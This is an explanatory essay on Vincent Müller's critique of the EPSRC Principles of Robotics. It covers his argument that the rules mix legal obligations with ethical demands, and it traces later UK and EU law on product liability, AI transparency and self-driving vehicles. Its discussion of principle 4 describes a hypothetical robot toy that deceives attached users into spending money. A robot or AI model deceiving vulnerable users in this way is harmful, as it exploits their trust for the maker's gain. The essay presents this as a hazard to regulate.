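# Vincent C. Müller's critique of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics

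## The Principles of Robotics and their review in 2016

The Principles of Robotics are five rules for people who design, build and use robots. Two British research councils convened the group that drafted them in 2010. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, a five-page comment in the journal *Connection Science*, the philosopher Vincent C. Müller (2017) argued that the rules fail to separate legal obligations from ethical demands. A legal obligation is something the law of a given country already requires, with sanctions for breach, while an ethical demand is something a person morally ought to do, whether or not any law requires it. Müller agreed with the rules' general direction and wanted the drafters to revise them so that readers could see which were already law and which went further.

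### The retreat of September 2010

The two councils are public bodies that fund research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) provides most of the funding for robotics in the UK, according to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) funds subjects such as philosophy, history and the arts.

The meeting grew partly out of two EPSRC-funded projects on robots and society that Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, had run. According to the university's case study for the REF, the UK's periodic assessment of university research, Winfield presented the findings to EPSRC's Societal Impact Panel, and this led to an invitation to co-organise a workshop with the AHRC.

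Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath and one of the drafters, recalled in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that council officials feared the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and told participants that this would be a severe threat to the economy. Bryson also recalled that the government was concerned about particular people who had been promoting fear of robots in the media, and wanted to turn attention towards safety. This is one participant's memory, more than five years after the event, although Bryson reports checking it with other drafters, who agreed. The published text supports the account on one point, since a note on public relations warns that roboticists could end up in the same position as scientists working on genetic modification, where nothing they told the press had any effect.

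Nobody had asked the group for a document, but they spent much of the last day writing rules. Bryson had the impression that EPSRC wanted only the discussion, or perhaps only for a meeting to have taken place, and that the academics wanted something to show for their time. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson et al., 2017) lists the fourteen drafters with their affiliations. They included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the lawyer Lilian Edwards, the philosopher Tom Sorell, an industrial roboticist and a member of a school of performance. Several were engineers.

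### The five rules

Each rule comes in two wordings, a "semi-legal" one and a looser one for a general audience, and a commentary follows. Müller observes that the first four semi-legal rules each open with a statement of fact and then add what "should" happen, while the fifth has only the "should". In plain words they are these:

1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. The drafters compare guns and knives, which most societies control and do not ban.

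2. Humans are the responsible agents, and robots are not. People should design and operate robots, as far as is practicable, so that they comply with existing law and with fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy. The commentary describes a care robot that sends a patient's data to a hospital round the clock. The medical benefit has to be balanced against the patient's right to privacy and to refuse treatment.

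3. Robots are products, and the way people design them should assure their safety and security. Here the drafters point to the standards and testing that already cover household appliances and toys, and ask for something similar against hacking. They also deleted a phrase that would have let makers or owners build "self-defence" into a robot, and remarked that this went further than existing law.

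4. Robots are manufactured things. Designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The commentary imagines a robot toy to which a user has become attached, and whose manufacturer then claims that it has needs that cost the family money. The drafters found this the hardest rule to word.

5. It should be clear which person has legal responsibility for a robot. The drafters preferred the British arrangement for cars, where a public register records a keeper for each vehicle, to the arrangement for dogs and cats, where no one has to register as the owner.

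The exception in the first rule caused trouble from the start. Replying to readers of his blog post *Revisiting Asimov*, Winfield (2011) called it the part of the new rules he was least happy with. He described it as a pragmatic compromise, because armed military robots already existed and the people working on them would probably have rejected the whole set without it. Bryson similarly says that most of those present had pacifist wishes but came to accept that the document would lose its influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false.

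The general-audience wordings are shorter than the semi-legal ones, but they also omit some of the substance. The popular version of the second rule drops the opening claim about responsible agents and the qualification "as far as is practicable", so it requires compliance with the law without reservation. The semi-legal version of the fifth rule refers to "legal responsibility", while the popular version requires only that people can find out who is "responsible". Readers of the popular version cannot tell whether the rule concerns legal or moral responsibility.

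Müller uses standard terms to tell these apart. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties. It may be a human being (a natural person) or a body such as a company or a state (a juridical person). Liability means being legally answerable for harm, through punishment if it is criminal and compensation if it is civil. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for an action, regardless of the law.

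In their commentary on the second rule, the drafters write that when a robot's actions break the law, the responsibility, "legal and moral", always lies with one or more human beings. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian because its maker skipped a test. The company, a juridical person, may owe the pedestrian compensation. A manager may face prosecution if the criminal law covers the omission. An engineer who knew about the skipped test and kept quiet may deserve blame even if no court could hold them responsible.

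Seven "high-level messages" accompany the rules and are addressed mainly to roboticists as a profession. The first, originally a "0th" rule, states that robots could do society immense good and that the group wants to encourage responsible research. Others urge roboticists to hold to the best standards of practice, take public concerns seriously and work with lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and artists. One commits them to contacting journalists who publish erroneous stories. The sixth is a question about whether there are limits to what researchers should make openly available. The drafters favoured open-source software but were uneasy about what an amateur hacker might do with a robot.

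### Asimov's laws and the turn to people

The drafters had Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in mind, which first appeared in the 1942 short story *Runaround*. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. In an April blog post, Bryson (2016) wrote that the Principles were meant to correct and replace these laws, which much of the public takes for a solution to the ethics of artificial intelligence.

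Boden and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting Asimov's laws. Asimov invented them as fictional devices, and his own stories depend on their loopholes. No robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, or understand every order, since even people get confused about what instructions mean. The drafters give most weight to the objection that Asimov's laws tell robots how to behave, as if robots were people, whereas a real law has to bind the humans who design and use robots. This objection would still stand if a robot understood every order perfectly, because it concerns who can be the subject of a rule.

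Bryson's commentary shows that the first three Principles closely follow the laws of Asimov that they replace. Asimov forbade robots to kill. Since a robot is not a responsible party, the first Principle instead tells people not to make robots into tools for killing. Asimov also required robots to obey orders, which the drafters changed to a requirement that robots conform to ordinary laws and standards. They replaced self-protection with product safety, reasoning that robots have no selves to protect and that humans are the ones who need protection.

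Others had proposed ethical guidance for robotics before the drafters did. Winfield, in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Alan Winfield (ROB0070)*, told a parliamentary inquiry that the earliest European work to set out ethical considerations for robotics was the Roboethics Roadmap of EURON, a network of European robotics researchers. The earlier attempt closest in form came from the United States, where in 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed three "laws of responsible robotics", also as a replacement for Asimov's. The first forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the combined system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people in ways appropriate to their roles. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can hand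 over control smoothly.

Murphy and Woods, like the drafters a year later, held that people are responsible for a robot's failures. All five Principles are instructions to people, but only the first of Murphy and Woods's three laws has a human as its subject. The other two take the form "a robot must", though in practice they set tasks for designers. Murphy and Woods were more explicit than the drafters about a matter that later troubled Müller. They wrote that meeting the legal minimum is not enough and that professional ethics demands more.

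### A living document that stayed the same

Boden and colleagues describe the rules as a "living document", intended to inform debate and not as "hard-and-fast laws". In an even more tentative post of May 2011, Winfield presents the rules as a first draft and their wording as a negotiated compromise, and invites criticism by comment or e-mail. The drafters had circulated the text among British roboticists in February 2011 and taken it to a workshop at the European Robotics Forum in Sweden in April. Winfield wrote that EPSRC was collecting the responses, but that the rules had not yet been revised to reflect them.

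The five rules that Winfield posted as a draft differ only slightly, in punctuation and conjunctions, from the five that *Connection Science* printed in 2017, and the drafters say in an afterword that they left the principles and messages unchanged. Meanwhile, other bodies had begun to use them. In April 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Boden and colleagues say that the standard incorporates the Principles. Bryson, who attended two or three of the meetings that prepared it, a little more cautiously calls it heavily influenced by them, and gives the example that it lists deception and anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were human) among the ethical hazards. People were therefore already relying on text that its writers had called a draft before anyone formally reviewed the Principles.

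### The Sheffield workshop

The review took place on 4 April 2016 in Sheffield, at the annual convention of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), the UK's main learned society for research in the field. Tony Prescott chaired the workshop. Winfield and Bryson sat on the organising committee with Madeleine de Cock Buning and Noel Sharkey, so two of the drafters helped to run the examination of their own work. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, the editorial to the special issue that followed, report that the organisers put out an open call for commentaries and asked contributors to apply three tests:

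- Validity: whether the Principles are correct about what robots are (tools and products, for example) and about how robots and people stand to each other, or are mistaken, misleading or out of date.
- Sufficiency: whether they are broad enough to cover the important issues in regulating real robots.
- Utility: whether developers, users and lawmakers can make practical use of them, or whether vagueness and exceptions such as the one for national security get in the way.

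The organisers received fourteen submissions, from robotics, law, social science and the humanities, and accepted all of them. Prescott, Winfield and colleagues (2016) edited the proceedings, *AISB 2016 symposium on the principles of robotics*, which carry the date of the workshop. One hotly debated question was whether a robot could ever be more than a machine or a tool.

The participants then voted on fourteen proposed "amendments, additions, or reflections". Prescott and Szollosy write that nine passed by majority vote, but their breakdown accounts for only seven, six with strong support (67% or more in favour) and one with 53%. It places several of the rest between 33% and 47%. Perhaps abstentions explain the gap, since a proposal could pass with 47% in favour if fewer voted against it, but Prescott and Szollosy give no figures for abstentions or votes against. Nor do they state what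 any of the proposals said, so the editorial does not show whether one of them asked for law and ethics to be kept apart. They refer readers to *Rapporteur's report* (Szollosy 2017), which summarises the papers and the discussion. The workshop participants agreed unanimously that "the Principles should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process".

*Connection Science* published the commentaries in two issues in 2017, after peer review and revision, along with a piece Noel Sharkey wrote after the workshop. The first issue contains the Principles, in print for the first time, followed by Bryson's account of their meaning, papers on their philosophical commitments and possible use in law, and a paper on weapons. The second addresses particular questions about rules two to five and ends with the rapporteur's report.

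Müller's comment is in the first issue. He had come to Sheffield at Prescott's invitation. He held posts at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and at the University of Leeds, and by the time of publication he chaired the group on ethical, legal and socio-economic issues at euRobotics, the European robotics association. His objection concerns two of the organisers' three tests, sufficiency and utility, and he declined to discuss whether the Principles are ethically correct.

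## Müller's argument for separating law from ethics

Müller mostly objects to the word "should" in all five rules, because a reader cannot tell from it whether a rule is a legal obligation or an ethical demand. He leaves aside whether the Principles are ethically correct, does not ask whether it helps to open a rule with a statement of fact such as "Robots are products", and barely discusses the seven high-level messages.

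The drafters' own labels give Müller's argument some support. Boden and colleagues call the rules "ethical principles" in their abstract but describe the formal wording as "semi-legal". In 2011, Winfield presented the same five rules as "moral precepts".

### The argument in steps

Müller starts from the claim that legality and ethical rightness are logically independent, so a legal action may be unethical and an ethical action may be illegal. He gives no examples, but breaking a promise to visit a lonely relative can be wrong even though it is legal, and hiding a refugee from a murderous government can be right even if it is a serious crime under that government's laws.

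Müller then extends the claim from actions to rules. Someone who accepts an ethical rule against breaking promises need not think that there is, or should be, a law against it. Someone can also accept a law requiring everyone to drive on the left without believing that driving on the left is ethically better. He adds, however, that in an ideal state one would hope for laws with an ethical basis.

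The whole argument runs roughly like this:

1. Because law and ethics are independent, knowing that people ought to do something does not tell a reader whether the law requires it.
2. The Principles use a single "should" for both and do not mark the difference.
3. A reader may therefore treat a rule as optional when the law of their country already binds them to it, and risk punishment.
4. The Principles also leave out ethical demands that go beyond the law, so the document covers less than it could.

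Engineers are especially likely to make the mistake in step 3. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) advises writers of technical standards to reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An engineer who works with such standards has some reason to read "should be designed using processes which assure their safety" as advice. In a separate document, which cites a 2018 resolution, ISO forbids standards writers even to recommend compliance with the law. ISO considers such wording misleading because compliance "can never be simply recommended". Müller's complaint is nearly the same, but he wants the drafters of the EPSRC Principles to spell out legal requirements, whereas ISO keeps them out of its standards.

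Step 4 does not follow from the others. A document could use one word for both law and ethics and still make demands that go beyond the law. Finding out whether the Principles do so requires comparing each rule with the law at the time.

Step 3 also has a complication. Müller suggests that a revised text should declare current UK law not clearly unethical, and infers that roboticists have an obligation to follow it. If he means an ethical obligation, as he seems to, then the legal obligations are also ethical demands, and the drafters were right to present them that way, but they failed to tell readers that a court can enforce some of the rules.

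### Weapons

Müller points out that the law already severely restricts making and selling weapons, and that violating these restrictions is a crime. In European countries, only states may have weapons of war, while private persons can obtain licences for some small firearms and other weapons. Since principle 1 allows state weapons through its exception for national security, he concludes that it essentially restates existing law. He thinks the drafters should describe the law and then say whether they want special limits on robots.

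If they do, he thinks they need to show why a robotic weapon is worse than another kind, since designing weapons is legal and, in his view, arguably ethical. He adds that a ban that also covered the police would go beyond both current law and generally accepted ethics. He doubts that the principle belongs in the list, let alone at the top.

As Müller describes the law, however, principle 1 is stricter than the law. Where private individuals can get handgun licences, a company may design a handgun for that market, but under principle 1 it should not design a robot for the same purpose, because a private sale does not serve national security. The drafters knew that they were asking for something new. They write in their commentary that the rule, "if adopted", limits what companies can do commercially with robots, and that they consider it essential if people are to accept robots as safe in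 civil society. In 2011 Winfield told a reader of his blog that it was "clearly paramount" to establish that robots designed to be lethal are unacceptable in civil society.

In a note of March 2023, Bryson wrote that the drafters had allowed lethal robots only in war, not in policing, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. Neither wording of the principle mentions the police, and this is one drafter's explanation, given more than twelve years after the retreat. Müller was right to ask the drafters which kind of restriction they meant, but it seems wrong to say that they only restated the law.

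### "As far as is practicable"

Müller has several objections to principle 2, which asks that robots comply "as far as is practicable" with existing laws and with fundamental rights and freedoms. The drafters put laws and rights "in one bag", which is the mixing he opposes. He finds "freedoms" superfluous, since freedoms are rights. He thinks the opening statement about responsible agents is only loosely connected to the demand that follows. He also wants the drafters to explain or remove "as far as is practicable", since people cannot normally argue that they will obey the law only to that extent.

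Similar phrases do occur in the law. Under section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its design and construction make it safe. This would cover a factory robot arm. But there the phrase sets how much safety the law requires, so a designer who has done everything reasonably practicable has fully complied. In principle 2 the phrase qualifies compliance itself, which suggests that partial compliance might be acceptable.

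The phrase can be read more charitably, because in principle 2 it is the robot that should comply with the law. A designer cannot guarantee that a robot will never break a law if it learns or if its users make it do unexpected things, and the drafters mention both possibilities in their commentary. On this reading, the phrase describes what a designer can build into a robot, without excusing the designer from anything. But the drafters never explain the phrase, so Müller's request still stands.

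They do explain why they restated the law. Designers, they write, "are not lawyers and need to be reminded" that protective laws and human rights standards sometimes limit how well a robot can do its task. Müller does not consider this purpose. It is reasonable, though a reminder would be more useful if it told designers which laws to look up.

### Robots that nobody sells

Principle 3 calls robots products. Müller replies that some robots are not products in the legal sense because nobody sells them commercially. When a company does sell a robot, all of product law applies, including the manufacturer's liability for damage that arises in intended use and its duty to provide a warranty. For-profit and non-profit makers therefore have different obligations, and Müller wants the principle to state them.

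Müller's conclusion is sounder than the reason he gives for it. The *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which covers liability for defective products, defines "product" as any goods, whether or not they have been sold, so a laboratory prototype counts. The difference that concerns Müller appears in the Act's defences. A maker is not liable if they can show that they never supplied the product to anyone else, or that they supplied it outside any business and made it without a view to profit. Someone who builds a robot as a hobby and gives it to a neighbour would therefore have a defence.

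Workplace rules differ again, because the designer's duty under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to any trade, business or other undertaking, "whether for profit or not". A university that designs a robot for a hospital's staff to use at work can therefore have the same duty as a company. Müller is right that the drafters needed to say who has which obligations, but dividing makers into for-profit and non-profit would not have been enough.

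Boddington (2017), another contributor to the journal's review, raises a similar objection to the demand for safety. *EPSRC principles of robotics* calls the demand redundant because consumer law has long required products to be safe and fit for purpose. As originally enacted, the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* made it a crime to supply consumer goods that were not reasonably safe, punishable by up to six months in prison. Boddington allows that restating the law may be adequate if the drafters only wanted to assure the public that robots would not disrupt the law. According to Bryson, this was close to their overall goal, which was to communicate that responsibility for a robot was no different from responsibility for other manufactured goods, and that existing law should therefore be adequate. Bryson also grants part of Müller's point, since some conceivable robots, such as unique works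 of art, are not like commercial products.

The drafters nevertheless made one demand under principle 3 that clearly exceeds the law, a ban on "self-defence" by robots. Their example is a robot with built-in taser shocks against thieves and vandals. They write that under existing law, the general question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without reasonable excuse. That would allow some armed robots, but the drafters wanted none, because they held that human safety always matters more than the safety of machines.

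The drafters do what Müller asks for when they describe the law, say that they are going further and give a reason, but they do this only in the commentary, which he does not discuss. The short statement of principle 3 mentions only "safety and security", so nobody could tell from it that the principle rules out a robot with a taser.

### Deception

Deceiving people is usually unethical but not illegal. Müller notes that financial gain changes this, since sellers already have a legal obligation not to deceive buyers. He takes the drafters' demand for a transparent "machine nature" to mean that people should not present a robot as something else, such as a living being. He is not sure why they singled out this deception rather than, for example, deceptive advertising.

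He then concedes that the law at the time did not require avoiding this deception, though he expected cases to be rare, given the hardware. This weakens his larger argument, because if the law did not require a robot's machine nature to be transparent, then even the short form of principle 4 contained an ethical demand that went beyond the law.

The drafters singled out this deception because of cases like the robot toy whose maker profits from a user's attachment. They did not object to a robot that sometimes gives an impression of real intelligence, and thought this could even be desirable. In 2011, Winfield gave children and people with cognitive impairments as examples of vulnerable users, and he mentioned the "Tamagotchi effect", named after a virtual pet that its owner had to look after.

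The drafters therefore proposed that anyone who owns or interacts with a robot should be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is, and perhaps what its maker built it to do. They suggested visible bar codes, or a database where parents could look up a toy's functions. This goes further than Müller's reading of the principle, because parents may know that a toy is a robot without knowing that its maker designed it to encourage purchases.

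### "The person" and the register

Müller considers principle 5 a clear case of restating the law. Legal persons are liable for their actions and the law determines how, so nobody needs to demand it. He also thinks "person" should read "legal person", since the manufacturer will typically be a company. He doubts that each robot has only one such person, because the user, the seller and the manufacturer can all have responsibilities at the same time. He also wants the drafters to distinguish liability from moral responsibility.

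Two of these corrections would be unnecessary in a statute. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" in an Act of Parliament includes companies and other bodies, and the singular includes the plural unless the contrary intention appears. But the Principles are not a statute, and the drafters wrote them for people who are mostly not lawyers.

The drafters are inconsistent about companies. They write that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage "a human will be to blame", and suggest a licence recording "the responsible human who acquired it", although a hospital's robot would normally belong to the hospital. They are more careful about the number of parties, writing that a designer and a user might share the fault when a robot malfunctions because of both design problems and the user's modifications. Boddington shares Müller's doubt about "the person" and thinks that identifying just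 one may be unrealistic in a complex setting such as a hospital ward.

Müller's claim that principle 5 restates the law depends on how one reads "attributed". If the principle means only that somebody must be liable, it is superfluous. But in the popular version, people should be able to find out who is responsible, which is a new demand for traceability. Most of the commentary is about how to meet that demand. The drafters preferred a register, which might cover all robots or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as a robot that roams outside a house or works in a school. They also consider a searchable online licence for every robot. Bryson gives the example of a car that has crashed into your house. Even if the car is empty, you can identify its owner from the number plate, and the same should be possible with a robot.

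Product law already provided a limited form of this. Under the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, the victim of a defective product can ask a supplier to identify the producer. A supplier who does not name the producer or their own supplier within a reasonable time becomes liable for the damage. This helps a victim who knows where the robot came from, but not someone who finds a stranger's robot in their living room wall.

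Müller's complaint that the Principles contain no demands beyond the law therefore fits the short statements, which are all that he quotes, better than the whole document. Even among the short statements, principles 1 and 4 make demands beyond the law. His complaint that readers cannot tell law from ethics is stronger, and the commentary gives it some support. The drafters put the ban on robots armed for self-defence and the proposal for a register in the commentary, so someone who reads only the five rules will miss them.

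### The proposed revision

Müller's remedy has two parts, one legal and one ethical. In the legal part, the drafters would state the basic obligations in a particular jurisdiction and whom they bind, treating those who use robotics for profit separately from those who do not, such as researchers. They would also say whether the Principles are meant only for the UK, and identify any laws they thought should change. Müller himself suggests changing the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance by the British state.

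The ethical part would contain demands that go beyond the law, each with a reason. Müller suggests basing these reasons on basic values, such as non-deception and respect for privacy, and on consequences for people's welfare. He also wants the drafters to identify any ethical demands that they do not expect or wish to become law. They would then list open questions, including known but unresolved problems, and admit that nobody yet knows how robots will affect society. He would probably move principle 2 to the top because it is more fundamental than the others.

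*The Highway Code*, the official guide to road use in England, Scotland and Wales, shows that a short public document can distinguish legal requirements from advice. It uses "MUST" or "MUST NOT" in capitals for legal requirements, with a reference to the legislation, and words such as "should" for advice. Under one rule, drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross at a junction, but they MUST give way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing.

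The Code also shows that advice can have legal effects. Nobody faces prosecution merely for ignoring a "should", but a court may use the failure as evidence in deciding who is liable. A revised version of the Principles would need to warn readers if its ethical demands could have the same effect.

### Principle 5 in two parts

The following version of principle 5 illustrates Müller's method, though he does not rewrite any of the principles himself. The legal part simplifies the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* as Parliament passed it, and the ethical part adapts the drafters' commentary.

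In Great Britain, if a defect in a robot injures someone or damages their private property, the law requires the producer to compensate them. The same duty applies to a company that sold the robot as its own brand, or a business that imported it from outside the European Union to supply it to others. If several parties are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. A supplier who does not identify the producer or their own supplier when the victim asks may also have to pay. The law provides defences, including one for makers who never supplied the robot to anyone. Ethically, any person or organisation that keeps a robot in a public place should enter their name in a public register, even where no law requires it, because people harmed by a robot cannot use their legal rights if they do not know whom to approach. Parliament should make registration compulsory. It remains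 open whether robots that never leave a private home should be exempt, and whether a hospital that leases a robot should register it or leave that to the leasing company.

The legal part applies only to defective products, so a fuller version would also have to cover careless users and criminal liability. It would need revision whenever Parliament changed the law. The ethical part commits its writers to a compulsory register, whereas the drafters offered registration as one of several possibilities and said it needed more debate and consultation.

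## Does it matter that the Principles mix law and ethics?

Müller predicts that using a single "should" for both law and ethics will lead readers to mistake law for advice and leave the document with too few demands of its own. He gives no case of a roboticist who broke the law because a principle sounded optional, so whether the mixture matters depends largely on what the Principles were for and how well they have lasted. The drafters do not seem to have answered him by name. Bryson's paper for the same workshop does not mention him, and the drafters wrote their commentary years before his paper. Still, both Bryson's paper and the commentary contain reasons for mixing law and ethics.

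### The Principles as policy

Bryson regards the Principles as policy. A large though "perhaps arbitrary" share of the people concerned had accepted them as guidelines, and they appeared on government websites. Bryson says that much policy never becomes legislation, and that the common law allows for culture and precedent. On this view, a rule can be useful without first being classified as law or ethics.

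The drafters wanted to stop people treating robots as a special case. Bryson recalls that the academics were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard was people's eagerness to identify with machines, which could let a company or a government blame a robot for harm. The first three principles therefore put robots under the same legal framework as other products, and the last two make sure that users know this. Bryson describes principle 3 as partly an attempt to stop manufacturers from denying liability by claiming that robots are unique.

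If that was the purpose, restating the law is not a flaw in the Principles. Someone who knows that a toaster has to be safe may still wonder whether the same rules cover a machine that talks, learns and moves around the house, and it is useful to say that they do. A lawyer would already know this, but the drafters were writing partly for designers, who they thought needed reminding.

Mixing law and ethics may also help the Principles last longer. Bryson argues that policy documents, like national constitutions, should be hard to change because their purpose is to prevent dithering. Five short rules can stand for years without the updates that a list of one country's statutes would need whenever parliament changed them. Bryson does not direct this argument at Müller, but it is probably the best reply to his proposal for a separate legal part.

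However, if the drafters meant that existing law already covers robots, they could have said so. The semi-legal wording of principle 3 does not mention the law. In the popular wording, Boden and colleagues come closer by asking for safety and security "as with other products". A phrase such as "the law already requires" would have served Bryson's purpose even better, since people have more reason to trust robots if they know that a careless maker can be taken to court. Bryson's defence justifies restating the law, but not leaving readers unsure whether a rule is law.

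There is also little evidence that the policy worked. Bryson infers some success from people marking the document's fifth anniversary, but reports that none of the other drafters consulted was entirely happy with the result.

### When compliance is not enough

Boddington, who found the safety rule redundant beside consumer law, also considers safety a minimum ethical goal. A robot can be safe and still do damage. Boddington imagines a hospital robot that helps elderly patients to drink. It never spills, scalds anyone or gives a patient too much. But patients who drink more may wet the bed more often, and staff may respond by fitting catheters. Some patients may then become permanently incontinent and need specialist accommodation when they leave. Others may fall on the way to the toilet. These effects may be worst when the robot is particularly good at its task.

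The robot in this example has no obvious defect, so a demand to look for such effects would probably be the kind Müller wanted, one that goes beyond product law. Boddington recommends that designers also take account of the norms and regulations of the place where a robot will work, such as a hospital's standards on treating patients with dignity. These rules are hard to fit into Müller's scheme because they are not the law of a jurisdiction, yet a nurse who ignores them can lose their job, so they are not simply ethical demands either. A revised version of the Principles would need a place for them.

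Boddington also warns that if the Principles are meant only to comply with existing law, they may divert attention from improving it. Müller's proposal would help because the drafters would have to name the laws they wanted changed.

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues that complying with existing laws and human rights is not enough, because they were not written with robots in mind. A companion robot that people welcome as a friend can collect information in their most private surroundings, and in Sharkey's view there was little legislation about who else could see it. The Human Rights Act does not explicitly stop anyone from leaving an old person in the near-exclusive care of robots. For children, Sharkey finds no explicit protection except the law on neglect. Sharkey wants something like a digital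 bill of rights, but without unnecessary new rules.

Sharkey's examples cast some doubt on Bryson's belief that existing laws should be adequate. The lack of an explicit rule does not prove that the law has a gap, however, since courts often apply general rights to new situations. The examples also suggest a benefit of separating law from ethics that Müller mentions only briefly, which is that gaps in the law are easier to find when a text sets out what the law requires.

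A separate legal part would raise a further problem because the Principles never define "robot". Readers cannot apply a list of legal duties unless they know which machines it covers. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for legislation on "smart robots", a term that still has no settled definition, according to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*. The members of RoboLaw, a research project funded by the European Commission, saw no purpose in looking for an all-encompassing definition. According to Robohub's *RoboLaw*, they regarded "robot" as a word from science fiction, not a technical term in engineering or law.

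RoboLaw's position seems right for the legal half of a revised text, because each statute has its own scope. One covers goods, another covers machinery and a third covers AI systems, and a single robot may fall under all three. The ethical half would still need some definition of "robot", because if owners ought to register their robots, they need to know whether, for example, a self-propelled lawnmower counts.

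### Did later documents separate the two?

Some later writers copied the mixture of law and ethics. In December 2016, the Robotics Law Journal (2016) reported that the Good Robot Design Council had launched "5 Laws of Robotics", which closely follow the popular wording of the Principles. The first bans designing robots as weapons, now without the exception for national security. The second says that robots should comply with existing law, including privacy, and the third that they should not misrepresent their capabilities. Silicon Valley Robotics' *The 5 Laws of Robotics*, a commentary on such a list, concedes that compliance across several jurisdictions is technically very complex, and warns that companies that neglect it will face court cases and insurance claims. Readers of the commentary at least learn that the second rule has legal consequences.

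The British standard BS 8611 (2016), which drew on the Principles, concerns ethical risk assessment. Designers look for hazards such as deception and try to reduce them. They can do this without knowing whether a law already forbids the hazard, so they can use the method without answering Müller's question.

European institutions moved closer to what Müller wanted. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended a code of ethical conduct for roboticists alongside civil law rules on robotics. *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (Robohub, 2017) called the code the most important of the recommendations because engineering degrees rarely include ethics classes.

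The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, separate law from ethics most clearly. They say that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical, and technically and socially robust, but they give guidance only on the last two requirements, on the assumption that everyone must obey the law anyway. Readers are unlikely to mistake a legal obligation for advice, but they do not learn what their legal obligations are, which Müller wanted the drafters of the Principles to explain.

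In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi gave this kind of separation a theoretical basis by distinguishing hard from soft ethics. People use hard ethics when they argue about what the law should be, including when they want to change it. Soft ethics concerns what they ought to do beyond complying with the law. Müller's revised Principles would contain both, since they would propose changes to the law as well as demands beyond it. Floridi adds that soft ethics makes sense only where the law is already morally acceptable. This resembles Müller's suggestion that the drafters should declare UK law not clearly unethical before asking roboticists to follow it.

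The later documents therefore do not settle the dispute. They show that guidelines can keep law and ethics apart, but the expert group did this by leaving the law out, so it had no legal part to keep up to date.

### Safety law in December 2026

That work would have been considerable. Since Müller wrote, European lawmakers have changed the rules relevant to principles 3, 4 and 5, and several of the changes have not yet taken effect.

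For principle 3, the most important new law on compensation is the EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, a distinction close to the one Müller drew between for-profit and non-profit makers. Member states must turn the directive into national law. It does not apply in Great Britain, where the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* remains in place.

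The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, but these do not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The lawmakers' reasons included late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

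The same regulation moves machinery, which includes many robots, out of the AI Act's main scheme. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This gives some support to both Bryson and Sharkey. Many robots will stay under the ordinary law for their type of product, as Bryson wanted, but lawmakers concluded that this law needed new requirements for AI.

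### Finding the responsible party

There is still no general register of robots in the UK or the EU, so the drafters' main proposal under principle 5 remains an ethical demand. The law requires traceability only for particular kinds of machine. By 2016, as Bryson pointed out, some countries were introducing mandatory licensing for drones. The new Product Liability Directive helps people who know where a product came from. If they cannot identify a liable business in the EU, they can ask the distributor, which becomes liable unless it names one within a month.

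Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for self-driving cars. Every vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically a manufacturer or software company, that is responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, a licensed operator has duties as well. This fits Müller's doubt that a robot has only one responsible person. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking an ordinary car can drive itself, which is close to the concern about deception in principle 4. In June 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, most of these duties do not yet apply to companies.

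### Robots, chatbots and disclosure

The law on principle 4 has changed most. In 2017 Müller wrote that there was no legal obligation to avoid presenting a robot as something else. The EU now has one for many robots that use AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that people must receive this information clearly, and no later than the first interaction. Breaches of Article 50(1) can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

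A provider has this duty even if it gives the system away, so a charity that offers a talking robot under its own name may have it too. British law has no equivalent of Article 50, but a British company that sells a companion robot in the EU has to comply with it.

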